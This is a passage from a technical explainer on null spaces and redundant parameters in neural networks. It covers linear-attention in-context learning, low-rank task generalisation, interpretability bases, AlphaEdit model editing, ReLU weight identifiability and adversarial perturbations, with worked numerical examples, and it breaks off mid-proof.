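On prompts from the training distribution, every such block makes the same predictions as the optimal GD-β model.

Even when H has full rank, the block's weights are not unique. Multiplying b and c by any non-zero number and dividing V and u by the same number leaves the prediction unchanged. The same function can therefore have c = 1 and V = (Γ*)ᵀ, or c = 2 and V = (Γ*)ᵀ/2.

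Some entries of the product matrices never affect the prediction. The prediction is a single number in the bottom row of the output, so only the last row of the MLP's product matrix affects it. The last column of the key-query product, the matrix that produces the attention scores, has no effect because it multiplies the zero below the query. With d = 2, six entries of the MLP's product and three entries of the key-query product are therefore irrelevant. The individual matrices inside each product can also change without changing the product, as in any two consecutive linear layers.

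These redundancies leave predictions unchanged even on prompts whose inputs lie outside the data subspace, unlike the freedom that comes from the null space of H. Two optimal blocks with different weights could therefore make the same predictions on every prompt, or very different predictions once the inputs leave that subspace.

The rank condition excludes the example with H = diag(1, 0), where RΨ^½ has rank 1, and the theorem's description of the optimal blocks fails there. Set g = 0, c = 0 and V = 0, with b = (1, 0) and u = (0.8, 0). The prediction is then 0.8a₁q₁, which is optimal, although c is zero and Hu is not. In this block the prediction comes from the term bᵀauᵀq instead of the usual caᵀVq. This term acts as the rank-1 preconditioner ubᵀ, which is enough when the tasks have only one direction that affects the labels. With two or more such directions, the optimal preconditioner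 has rank at least 2 on the data subspace, so ubᵀ cannot replace it. Theorem 5.2 has no rank condition, so it applies to the example.

### What training selects

Theorem 6.3 describes which of the optimal GD-β models training reaches. It uses gradient flow on the expected loss over all prompts. From any starting values:

- the part of β in the range of H converges to the corresponding part of β*, and the part in the null space keeps its initial value;
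- the part of Γ in the space of matrices of the form HAH, where A is any d-by-d matrix, converges to the corresponding part of Γ*, and the part perpendicular to that space keeps its initial value.

The matrices Z perpendicular to that space are exactly those with HZH = 0. The loss depends on Γ only through RΓR, so its gradient with respect to Γ has the form RAR and has no component along any free direction. The free part of Γ therefore keeps its initial value, for the same reason as the null component in ordinary regression.

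Convergence of the other parts is harder to prove because the loss is not convex in β and Γ together. But for any fixed Γ, it is convex in β, with curvature bounded away from zero in the directions where the inputs vary. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that β converges first, and then track Γ once β is close to its limit.

In the two-coordinate example with uncorrelated tasks, when training starts at β = (1, −1) and a Γ with rows (0.1, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.5), it moves β₁ from 1 to 0 and Γ₁₁ from 0.1 to 0.8. The other four parameters keep their initial values. If all parameters start at zero, Γ ends at diag(0.8, 0). Gradient flow takes Γ to diag(0.8, 8) only if Γ₂₂ starts at 8.

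When the tasks are correlated, Γ* has 0.4 in its lower left corner, but gradient flow from zero still converges to diag(0.8, 0). So Γ* is not always the solution that gradient flow reaches from zero, nor is it always the solution with the smallest norm.

Theorem 6.3 covers GD-β but not the full block. Zhang and colleagues note that the block has a more complicated parameterisation, and they leave its training to future work. In the full block, the frozen part may change during training. The block's preconditioner is the transpose of cV, so a change in c would rescale the free part of the product even if the free part of V kept its initial value. The same thing happened with the linear map stored as a product of p and q. V is itself part of a product of two weight matrices, which gives training another way to change it.

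### Low-rank tasks

A zero in the preconditioner can also come from the tasks. Suppose that the inputs vary in every direction but the task covariance Ψ is rank-deficient, so that training never uses tasks in some directions. Theorem 5.2 then gives a unique Γ, because H has full rank. When H = I, its value along an eigenvector of Ψ with eigenvalue ψ is

ψ / (((M + 1)/M)ψ + (tr(Ψ) + σ²)/M),

which is zero if ψ is zero. With M = 8, no noise and tasks that vary only in the first coordinate, the formula gives diag(0.8, 0), the same matrix as for degenerate inputs.

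| | Degenerate inputs | Degenerate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input covariance H | diag(1, 0) | diag(1, 1) |
| Task covariance Ψ | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 0) |
| Γ* | diag(0.8, 0) | diag(0.8, 0) |
| Loss with diag(0.8, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss with diag(0.8, 8) | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Free entries of Γ | 3 | 0 |

When the tasks are degenerate, a₂ still averages zero, but chance correlations between the two input coordinates within a prompt give it a variance of 1/8. In training it contains no information about the task, so a non-zero Γ₂₂ only adds noise to the predictions and raises the loss by Γ₂₂²/8. Training therefore sets Γ₂₂ to zero, whereas with degenerate inputs the zero is just the value that the pseudo-inverse gives. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the matrix diag(0.8, 0) alone.

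A model with this preconditioner fails on the task w = (0, 1) even though the task can be inferred from the examples. The second entry of a is close to 1 in a long prompt, but the model gives that entry no weight. As the prompt grows, a₁ tends to zero, and so does the prediction for every query.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, work out how much such a model loses on new tasks. They consider inputs with covariance I and training tasks from an r-dimensional subspace, then test on tasks from another r-dimensional subspace at an angle θ to the first. As the training and test prompts grow without limit, the expected squared error of the optimal linear attention model tends to

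r sin²θ + σ².

The preconditioner approaches the projection onto the training subspace, and the error comes from the part of the test task that this projection removes. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 0 at θ = 0°, 1.25 at θ = 30° and 5 at θ = 90°.

Kwon and colleagues give the tasks a small variance ε in every direction and let ε go to zero before the prompts grow. This order matters because, if ε stayed fixed as the prompts grew, the formula for Γ would eventually give every direction a value close to 1, and the dependence on the angle would vanish. Their experiments use r = 5 and ε = 0.00001. With these settings, the preconditioner's value outside the main subspace is about 0.0004 for training prompts of 200 examples and would reach one half only at about 500,000 examples, so the tasks are effectively degenerate at ordinary prompt lengths.

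The outcome changes if each training task comes from one of two perpendicular r-dimensional subspaces, chosen at random. Kwon and colleagues prove that the optimal model then handles tasks from the subspaces in between, at any angle θ, although no training task came from them. The test error stays below σ² + δ if the training prompts contain more than

(2(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1)

examples and the test prompts are at least as long. For r = 5, no noise and δ = 0.1, that means more than 539 examples. A second theorem extends the result to K perpendicular subspaces, with K in place of the 2.

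The average covariance of the tasks explains this. Suppose half the training tasks in two dimensions are (t, 0) and half are (0, t), where t is standard normal. Each task uses only one coordinate, but the average of wwᵀ is half the identity, which has full rank. When there is no noise, the prediction qᵀΓa is linear in w, so its expected squared error depends on the task distribution only through that average. Tasks from a single normal distribution with covariance ½I would therefore lead to the same Γ. For linear attention, the benefit comes from covering more dimensions, not from splitting the tasks between separate subspaces.

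Kwon and colleagues tested both results with d = 20, r = 5 and no noise. They inserted the optimal weights directly into the linear model, so this test confirms the formulas but does not show that training produces those weights. They also trained a six-layer GPT-2 model for 100,000 steps on prompts of 150 examples. After training on two subspaces, the GPT-2 model's error fell almost to zero at every angle once the test prompts were long enough. After training on a single subspace, its error depended on the angle and matched the predicted value.

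Kwon and colleagues also ran a test with functions instead of weight vectors. They trained GPT-2 on multiples of a single cosine wave, and its error grew as the test functions included more of two other waves. A model trained on multiples of all three waves, with only one wave in each prompt, also learned their mixtures. The same pattern appeared with polynomials. These experiments suggest that the role of the span is not limited to linear attention, although no theorem covers GPT-2.

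The choice of tasks also affects how fast the model learns. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare two task distributions that span the same subspace: a single normal distribution and a mixture whose components lie in smaller, overlapping subspaces. They find that linear attention trained by gradient flow on the mixture first learns the shared directions and then quickly learns the rest. The time to convergence depends mainly on the number of shared directions. In their GPT-2 experiment, with 15 input coordinates and tasks spanning 12 dimensions, the loss also left its initial plateau sooner with the mixture. At the end of training, models trained on either distribution still fail on tasks outside the span.

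These theorems concern the optimal weights for the expected loss. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, study training on a finite number of prompts. They use the fact that qᵀΓa is a linear predictor whose inputs are the d² products of an entry of q with an entry of a. The earlier results on too few examples therefore apply, with prompts in place of examples. With fewer than d² training prompts, the data cannot determine Γ even if the inputs vary in every direction. Takanami and colleagues call training "data-rich" when the number of prompts exceeds d².

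In that regime, with long prompts and enough distinct tasks, the model's prediction splits into a signal and two noise terms. The signal comes from projecting *a* onto the subspace of the training tasks. The model learns this projection without any explicit penalty on its weights. One noise term depends on how typical the new task is of the training tasks. The other has a variance proportional to the squared length of the part of *a* outside the task subspace, because a finite training set leaves random errors in the entries of Γ that should be zero.

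For a new task from the training subspace, the part of a outside that subspace is only sampling error and shrinks as the prompt grows, but it does not shrink for a task from the whole space. Predictions for such a task therefore have two sources of error, because the projection removes part of the signal and the removed part then adds noise.

Takanami and colleagues derive these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that includes a non-rigorous step, so they do not call them theorems. Simulations with d = 60 agreed closely with the predictions. The paper also reports a sharp transition, as the rank of the training tasks changes, between a regime where the model cannot fully exploit the low-rank structure and one where it can. In the second regime, better performance on tasks from the training subspace comes with worse performance on tasks outside it.

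## Hidden layers and the limits of recovering a network's weights

The inputs to a hidden layer are the outputs, or *activations*, of the layer before it. The null-space proof applies to them because it works for any inputs. If some weighted sum of a layer's incoming activations is zero on every training example, adding any multiple of that sum's coefficients to a unit's incoming weights leaves the network's outputs on those examples unchanged. Nonlinear networks also have other redundancies. Under certain conditions, though, a network's outputs determine its weights, apart from the order and scale of its units.

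### Dependent activations

Take the inputs x = t(1, 2) from the running example and feed them to two ReLU units. The first unit reads x₁ and the second reads x₂, so their activations are

h₁ = ReLU(t) and h₂ = ReLU(2t) = 2 ReLU(t).

With output weights a₁ and a₂, the network outputs (a₁ + 2a₂)ReLU(t). The output weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) therefore give the same result on every training input, as they did in the linear model. The variance of ReLU(t) is about 0.34, so the activation covariance has rows (0.34, 0.68) and (0.68, 1.36), and its null space again consists of the multiples of (2, −1).

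Activations can be dependent even when the inputs vary in every direction. Suppose half the inputs lie on the ray t(1, 2) with t > 0, and the rest are spread over the quadrant where both coordinates are negative. The input covariance has rank 2, but both units output zero in the negative quadrant, so h₂ is still twice h₁ for every input. ReLUs can also raise the rank. On the original line, units that compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) are never both nonzero, and their activations have rank 2 although the inputs have rank 1. The rank of the inputs is therefore a poor guide to the ranks at later layers, and an analyst has to compute the activation covariance at each layer.

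In a layer with m units and d incoming activations of rank r, rank deficiency leaves the weights free to vary in m(d − r) dimensions. Changing the weights along these dimensions does not affect any later activations, so the free dimensions of different layers add up.

Gradient descent never changes the null component of the weights in a linear predictor, but it can in a hidden layer, because the earlier layers keep changing during training and this shifts the null space of the hidden layer's activations. A weight component that has no effect at the end of training may have had one earlier, and its value may be left over from that stage.

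### Backward gradients and synchronised units

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe three sources of redundant parameters: dependent activations, dependent backward gradients, and ReLU units that switch on for the same inputs. They measure redundancy with a *behavioural loss*, the average squared difference between the original network's outputs and an altered network's outputs on the training inputs. The ordinary training loss would not work, because it can stay the same when a network loses accuracy on one example and gains it on another.

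A unit's *pre-activation* is the weighted sum that enters its nonlinearity, and its *backward gradient* is the rate at which the network's outputs change with that sum. Suppose the later layers depend on two pre-activations, p₁ and p₂, only through p₁ + p₂. We can then change the weights to add any linear combination of the incoming activations to p₁ and subtract it from p₂ without changing the network's outputs. With d incoming activations, the weights can vary in d dimensions this way.

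Backward gradients, however, only describe the effects of very small changes. Suppose a unit squares its pre-activation, which is zero on every training input. The gradient is then zero, but moving the pre-activation by δ changes the unit's output by δ² and the behavioural loss by an amount proportional to δ⁴. The loss is therefore very flat in this direction, but not constant. This problem does not arise with linearly dependent activations, because some weight changes then leave the pre-activations exactly the same.

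Two ReLU units are *synchronised* if every training input turns both on or both off. Take training inputs that fill the two quadrants where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and compare these networks:

- 3 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)
- 3 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₂)

Each network outputs 3x₁ + x₂ when both coordinates are positive and zero when both are negative. At (1, −1), which never occurs in training, the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. Neither the inputs nor the activations are linearly dependent in this example.

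Synchronised units turn on and off together, so a matrix C and its inverse can mix the weights on either side of them, as with two consecutive linear layers. Bushnaq and colleagues restrict C to non-negative entries so that the mixed pre-activations keep their signs. A block of s synchronised units with linearly independent pre-activations has s² free dimensions, whereas without synchronisation it would have s, one for the scale of each unit. Attention heads with identical attention patterns on all training inputs have a similar redundancy. Free dimensions from different sources can overlap, so adding the counts can overstate the total.

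### Curvature as a product of two matrices

To find flat directions, consider adding the matrix uvᵀ to a layer's weights, where v has one entry per incoming activation and u has one per unit. If f is the vector of incoming activations, the pre-activations change by (vᵀf)u. To first order the outputs change by (vᵀf)Ju, where J is the matrix of backward gradients. The behavioural loss is then approximately

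E[(vᵀf)²‖Ju‖²].

The *Kronecker-factored* approximation replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

(vᵀGv)(uᵀKu), with G = E[ffᵀ] and K = E[JᵀJ].

G is the second-moment matrix of the activations, and K is the corresponding matrix for the backward gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues take the approximation from James Martens and Roger Grosse, who tested its assumptions on small networks.

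The product is zero whenever either factor is zero, so if G has rank r out of d and K has rank s out of m, the approximate curvature has md − rs flat dimensions. For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 units, where G has rank 90 and K has rank 80, has 10,000 − 7,200 = 2,800 flat dimensions. The preconditioner of the linear transformer had d² − r² free dimensions for the same reason.

Every flat direction of the form uvᵀ found this way is also flat to second order in the network itself, because vᵀf or Ju is zero on every training input. But the approximation misses some flat directions. Suppose an activation is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, and the unit it feeds has a backward gradient of 1 when the activation is 0, and 0 otherwise. The weight between them has no effect on any output, so the true curvature along that weight is 0, but the approximation gives ½ × ½ = ¼.

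The approximation also treats each layer separately, so it misses redundancies that involve two layers. In a two-layer model that outputs the product qp, with q = p = 1, raising q slightly and lowering p by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order. The curvature matrix of the behavioural loss has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and its flat direction is (1, −1). Dropping the terms that link the two layers leaves diag(2, 2), which has no flat direction. The approximation misses the freedom to rescale a ReLU unit and the freedom to mix synchronised units for the same reason.

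### The interaction basis and later work

Activations in a trained network are rarely exactly dependent, so Bushnaq and colleagues count parameters relative to a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings with behavioural loss below ε. The *effective parameter count* is

2ε × d(log V)/dε.

If the loss is a sum of k squares, V is proportional to ε^(k/2) and the count is k. For a single parameter with loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the count is close to 1 when ε is far below 0.0001 and close to ½ when ε is far above it. Someone has to choose ε, just as they have to choose the threshold for numerical rank. For comparing training runs with different random seeds, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest matching ε to the variation between the runs.

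Bushnaq and colleagues also propose an *interaction basis*, a set of coordinates for each layer's activations. The procedure first drops directions in which the activations don't vary and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then rotates the axes towards the directions that affect the outputs most, and drops those that have no effect. As long as no two directions have equal effects, the result doesn't depend on the original coordinates, except for the signs of the axes. They conjecture that networks are easier to interpret in this basis.

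Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that needs less computation because it measures effects on the next layer instead of on the final output. They compared it with principal components on four models: a transformer trained on modular addition, a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the language models GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M. They measured how many interactions each model needs by deleting the weakest links between adjacent layers until accuracy fell or loss rose. The new basis isolated the relevant features better on the addition and CIFAR-10 models, and the CIFAR-10 model needed fewer interactions. On the language models, the interactions stayed relatively dense, and the features were no easier to interpret than principal components.

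The conjecture therefore did not hold up for language models, at least with this method. One possible reason is that the method allows no more features than a layer has dimensions. Language models may store more features than that, each active on only a few inputs.

Another line of research splits the weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which looks for components that add up to the network's weights. Each input should need only a few components, and each component should be simple, meaning low in rank and confined to few layers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, offer a version that scales better and is less sensitive to its settings. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends the approach to small transformers, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*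 (2026) applies an adversarial variant to language models.

These criteria do not determine what happens to the null component. In the running example, the weights (3, 1) could be a single component needed for every input, or the sum of (1, 2), which is needed for every input, and (2, −1), which is needed for none. Both decompositions add up to the original weights and use one component per input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* also describes a method that reconstructs the gradients of individual examples instead of the weights. In a linear predictor, those gradients have no null component.

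### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation produces an exact linear dependence in many transformers. It takes a vector of activations, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale gᵢ and adds a learned shift bᵢ.

Before the scale and shift, the vector's coordinates sum to zero, so it is perpendicular to (1, …, 1) on every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data. Dividing by the standard deviation also fixes the vector's length, but that constraint is not linear and adds no further freedom in the weights.

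The learned scale changes the null direction to (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d), provided that no scale is zero. For example, the vector (1, 1, 3, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it normalizes to (−1, −1, 1, 1). Scales of 1, 2, 4 and 4 then give (−1, −2, 4, 4). The null direction for these scales is proportional to (4, 2, 1, 1), and adding this vector to a unit's incoming weights changes its pre-activation by −4 − 4 + 4 + 4 = 0. With a learned shift, the same weight change would add a constant to the pre-activation on every input, which the unit's bias can cancel.

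Subtracting the mean also leaves the weights that write to the vector partly undetermined, because adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect after the subtraction. In GPT-2, every layer reads a shared vector, the *residual stream*, through layer normalisation, so adding a multiple of (1, …, 1) to the outgoing weights of any unit that writes to the stream does not change the predictions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units that write to 768 coordinates, which gives 3,072 free dimensions among 2,359,296 outgoing weights. Models that use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean, have neither freedom.

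TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, can remove these freedoms when it loads a model. It multiplies the learned scales into the next layer's weights and moves the shifts into that layer's biases, so the null direction is again (1, …, 1). It then subtracts the mean from each reading unit's incoming weights and from each writing unit's outgoing weights. The model's predictions stay the same apart from rounding, but the loaded weights differ from those that training produced.

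### Editing a model within the null space

*Model editing* changes what a language model states about a fact by altering its weights directly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, use the null space to keep such edits from disturbing other facts. They treat the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory. The incoming activations are a *key*, which encodes a subject and a relation, such as the latest Olympic Games and where they took place. The output is a *value*, which encodes the answer. The method has four steps:

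1. Run 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and collect their keys as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Exact zeros are rare, so eigenvalues up to 0.01 count as zero.
3. Let P be the projection onto those eigenvectors, and allow only edits of the form ΔP. Since PK₀ is close to zero, (W + ΔP)K₀ is close to WK₀.
4. Choose the Δ that best produces the new values, with penalties on large edits and on changes to earlier edits.

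In the running example, let W have the single row (3, 1), and let the preserved keys be the multiples of (1, 2). Suppose the output at the new key (1, 0) should drop from 3 to 1. Without the penalties, the edit is (−2, 1). The new weights are (1, 2), and the output at the preserved key (1, 2) is still 5. With the paper's penalty on large edits, the output would drop only 44% of the way, to 2.11. If the new key were (2, 4), no edit within the null space could change its output. The method can therefore store a new fact only through the part of the fact's key that lies in the null space, and the dimension of that space limits how many independent facts the method can store exactly.

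How strict the threshold of 0.01 is depends on the scale of K₀K₀ᵀ, which the paper writes as a sum over all the keys. With a sum, changing a row of W by a vector of length 1 in the permitted space changes that row's output on the preserved keys by at most 0.0003 (root mean square). The same threshold would allow a change of up to 0.1 if the matrix were an average over the keys.

Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in batches of 100 and compared the method with earlier methods, including MEMIT, which balances new facts against old ones without a projection. The table gives results for LLaMA3 with 8 billion parameters on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements.

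| Measure | Before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers the new answer | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| The same, on paraphrased prompts | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Success on neighbouring, unedited facts | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

The gain was much smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT already reached 98.6% on the first measure and AlphaEdit reached 99.8%. LLaMA3 also kept its scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits. But the last row of the table shows a large loss on neighbouring facts. This loss is consistent with the proof, which covers only the sampled keys and is exact only if the discarded eigenvalues are zero.

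Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran AlphaEdit's experiments with the original code. They confirmed the published results on all three measures, but not the quality of the generated text. Its fluency score was 8–15% lower than published, and its consistency with the new facts was several times lower. They suspected a fault in the code that generates text. Replacing that code improved the scores of unedited models, but edited models still produced incoherent text.

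The method also worked on Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3.2 models. On CounterFact, however, it raised the share of edits in which the model ranks the new answer above the original only from 46% to 49% on Phi-3, and from 13% to 45% on Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma-2 fails because it normalises the MLP's output, which would invalidate the projection's mathematics. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if the edit leaves the output for a preserved key unchanged, any later normalisation acts on the same vector as before. Normalisation could, however, interfere with calculating the new value to store.

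They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A model that chose between the old and new answers at random would score 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up by 5,000 edits. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-J's recovery, and they leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. General ability also declined. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

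### When outputs determine the weights of a ReLU network

Rescaling a ReLU unit, like swapping two hidden units, never changes a network's outputs. Rescaling means multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 5 ReLU(x₁) equals 2.5 ReLU(2x₁) for every input. The outputs can therefore determine the weights, at best, up to permutation and positive rescaling.

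Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, prove that the weights of a fully connected ReLU network of any depth can be recovered from its outputs under a condition on the network and a set of inputs. When the condition holds, any network with the same architecture and the same outputs on those inputs has the same weights, up to permutation and rescaling. The two networks therefore agree on all other inputs. If the set consists of the inputs that can occur in training, a network with zero population loss has recovered the weights that generated the targets.

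A short proof for one hidden layer shows the idea. Let

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁ᵀx + b₁) + … + aₕReLU(wₕᵀx + bₕ) + c.

Suppose that every aᵢ is non-zero and that the vectors wᵢ are linearly independent. Each hidden unit switches on or off at the boundary wᵢᵀx + bᵢ = 0. Suppose also that the inputs fill an *open region*, meaning one that contains a small ball around each of its points, and that every boundary crosses this region. Finally, suppose that a second network with h hidden units gives the same output as f throughout the region.

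1. The function f is linear except at the boundaries, where it bends. The second network must bend in the same places and has only h units, so each of its units shares a boundary with one of the original units. This fixes each wᵢ and bᵢ up to a common non-zero factor.
2. The slope of f changes by aᵢwᵢ across a boundary. For a given scale of the incoming weights, this fixes the outgoing weight.
3. A unit in the second network might still switch on at the opposite side of the boundary. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), reversing a unit changes f by a linear function with slope aᵢwᵢ. The wᵢ are independent, so these changes cannot cancel, and no unit can be reversed.

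Only permutations and positive rescalings remain, but this last step can fail without independence. For example, three units could have pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, all with outgoing weight 1. Because the pre-activations sum to zero, reversing all their signs leaves the network's output unchanged on the whole plane. At (1, 2), the original units output 1, 2 and 0, and the reversed ones output 0, 0 and 3, so both sums are 3. No permutation or positive rescaling turns one network into the other.

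The first step needs inputs that fill an open region. If the inputs all lie on the line t(1, 2), the conclusion can fail even for a single unit, because 5 ReLU(x₁) and 2.5 ReLU(x₂) both equal 5 ReLU(t). Rescaling cannot turn the incoming weights (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the two functions differ off the line, with outputs of 5 and 0 at (1, 0). On the line, the bend appears only where the line crosses the unit's boundary, and infinitely many boundaries pass through that point.

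An open region is not enough by itself. In the earlier example of synchronised units, the inputs filled two open quadrants, but the boundaries x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 did not pass through either one.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues identify the weights of deeper networks layer by layer. They also describe an earlier theorem for networks in which no layer is wider than the one before. Under this theorem, for any open region of inputs and any such network shape, there is a network whose outputs on that region determine its weights, provided it is compared only with generic alternatives. Such arguments are harder to apply when a layer has more units than the network has inputs, because the layer's activations cannot fill an open region of their own space. These theorems do not cover attention layers.

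Some researchers try to remove the permutation symmetry by designing each unit to have a distinct role, for example by fixing different weights in different units. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that this can fail when a layer's inputs lie in a subspace. On the line x₂ = 2x₁, a unit that can read only x₁ and a unit that can read only x₂ can compute exactly the same functions. But a pre-activation of 5x₁ requires a weight of 5 in the first unit and 2.5 in the second, so weight decay may favour one assignment of roles over the other.

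Bürgin and colleagues also analyse layers in which large, fixed random weights distinguish the units. For m units and inputs that span k dimensions, their lower bound on the smallest gap between two units contains the factor m^(−2/k). With 1,000 units, this factor is 0.87 when k = 100 and one millionth when k = 1. When the inputs vary in only one direction, a wide layer therefore contains many pairs of units that can swap roles with almost no effect.

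### Finite samples and approximate agreement

A finite training set cannot fill an open region of inputs. Each example with a single output imposes one equation on the weights, so a network with N parameters and n examples generally has at least N − n free dimensions. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a forum post, explains this count geometrically, and a commenter notes that it follows from a standard theorem in differential geometry. There are more free dimensions if the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights are linearly dependent across examples. The post suggests that this often happens when a network discards information, for instance when a ReLU layer maps two inputs to the same activations. But in preliminary experiments with about 20 parameters and four examples, the number of free dimensions poorly predicted which solution training found.

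Rescaling always leaves one free dimension per hidden ReLU unit, so the data only have to determine the remaining dimensions. A network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one output, with biases throughout, has 13 parameters. Rescaling leaves three dimensions free, so at least 10 examples are generally needed to determine the other 10.

Enough examples of the right kind can determine a network's weights locally. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for some finite set of inputs to distinguish a ReLU network from all nearby ones, up to rescaling. They also bound the size of that set, and later work gives a version of the condition that a computer can check. For networks with one hidden layer, no biases and normally distributed inputs, other work shows how many examples are enough for training to recover the weights of the network that produced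 the labels.

Most of these theorems assume that the outputs agree exactly. Approximate agreement is much weaker, as three ReLU units on a single input show:

(1/√δ)(ReLU(x + δ) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − δ)).

This function is a narrow triangular bump of height √δ with sides of slope 1/√δ. At δ = 0.0001, the height is only 0.01 but the slope is 100. As δ shrinks, the function approaches zero while its slope grows without limit, which requires ever larger weights. A network whose weights are all zero has nearly the same outputs when δ is small. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that such sequences of networks exist at any depth, provided the first hidden layer has at least three units. So even where a theorem guarantees unique weights, small errors in the measured outputs can correspond to arbitrarily large differences in the weights.

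## What happens when inputs leave the training subspace

Models that give identical predictions on the training inputs can disagree on an input with a component outside the training subspace. In the running example, the weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5/3, 5/3) all output 5t on the training inputs t(1, 2), so the training data give no reason to prefer one. At (1, 0), however, they output 1, 3 and 5/3.

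The disagreement comes from the null part of the input, which we can separate out as we did for the weights:

(1, 0) = 0.2(1, 2) + 0.4(2, −1).

The first part adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the output of every perfect predictor. The second part adds its dot product with the null component of the weights. For the weights (1, 2) + s(2, −1), this dot product is 2s, so the prediction is 1 + 2s, which can be any number. If the null component comes from random initial weights with mean 0 and variance 1, predictions at (1, 0) will vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.89, even though all runs agree on the training inputs.

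Projecting every input onto the data subspace before using the model would remove the disagreement. The input (1, 0) would become (0.2, 0.4), and every perfect predictor would output 1. That shared output could still be wrong. If the targets came from the rule 3x₁ + x₂, the correct output at (1, 0) is 3.

### Many small changes to a linear classifier's input

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input that makes a model give the wrong label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) shows how the null component of a linear classifier's weights can make such perturbations possible.

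The inputs have d coordinates, of which only k vary. For an input with label y, which is 1 or −1, those k coordinates are normally distributed with mean yw* and variance σ², where w* is a fixed vector. The other d − k coordinates are always zero. The sign of w*ᵀx is the best possible guess at the label. The weights on the zero coordinates don't affect this guess, and gradient descent leaves them at their random initial values.

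Now shift each of the zero coordinates by a small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction pushes the score towards the wrong label. If the initial weights there have a typical size of 1/√(d − k), the shifts together move the score by roughly ε√(d − k). Suggala and colleagues prove that, if w* is long enough, a shift of

ε = 2‖w*‖²/√(d − k)

is enough to change the labels of at least 95% of inputs, with high probability over the initial weights. If w* has length 2 and there are 10,000 zero coordinates, ε is 0.08. The coordinates that vary have a standard deviation of 1 when σ = 1.

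This perturbation is small in each coordinate, but its total length is 0.08 × √10,000 = 8, which is longer than a typical input unless more than about 60 coordinates vary. The theorem also gives the classifier's ordinary error rate as zero, which cannot be exactly true because the two normal distributions overlap. With these numbers, even the best classifier mislabels 2.3% of inputs.

The training data contain no labels off the subspace, so judging the new label wrong requires another standard. Suggala and colleagues use a reference classifier. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if it leaves the reference classifier's label unchanged. Here the reference is w*, which ignores the zero coordinates. For images, the reference would be human judgement. People know that faint specks in the corner of a picture do not turn a 3 into an 8, but a dataset with blank corners contains no evidence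 of this.

### The slope of a ReLU network off the subspace

Melamed and colleagues prove similar results for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

N(x) = u₁ReLU(w₁ᵀx) + … + uₘReLU(wₘᵀx).

The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. The training inputs lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ, leaving ℓ null dimensions. The incoming weights start as independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/d, and each outgoing weight uᵢ is randomly set to 1/√m or −1/√m. Gradient descent or SGD then trains only the first layer, using the logistic loss.

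Their first theorem concerns how steeply the output changes when an input x₀ moves off the data subspace. Suppose k of the units are active at x₀, meaning that their pre-activations are not negative. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is then the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units. The bound on its null part follows in four steps:

1. The null component of each wᵢ keeps its initial value throughout training, so it still consists of ℓ random coordinates with variance 1/d.
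2. These null components have no influence on training or on which units are active at x₀, because x₀ lies in the data subspace. The k null components in the sum are therefore still independent random draws.
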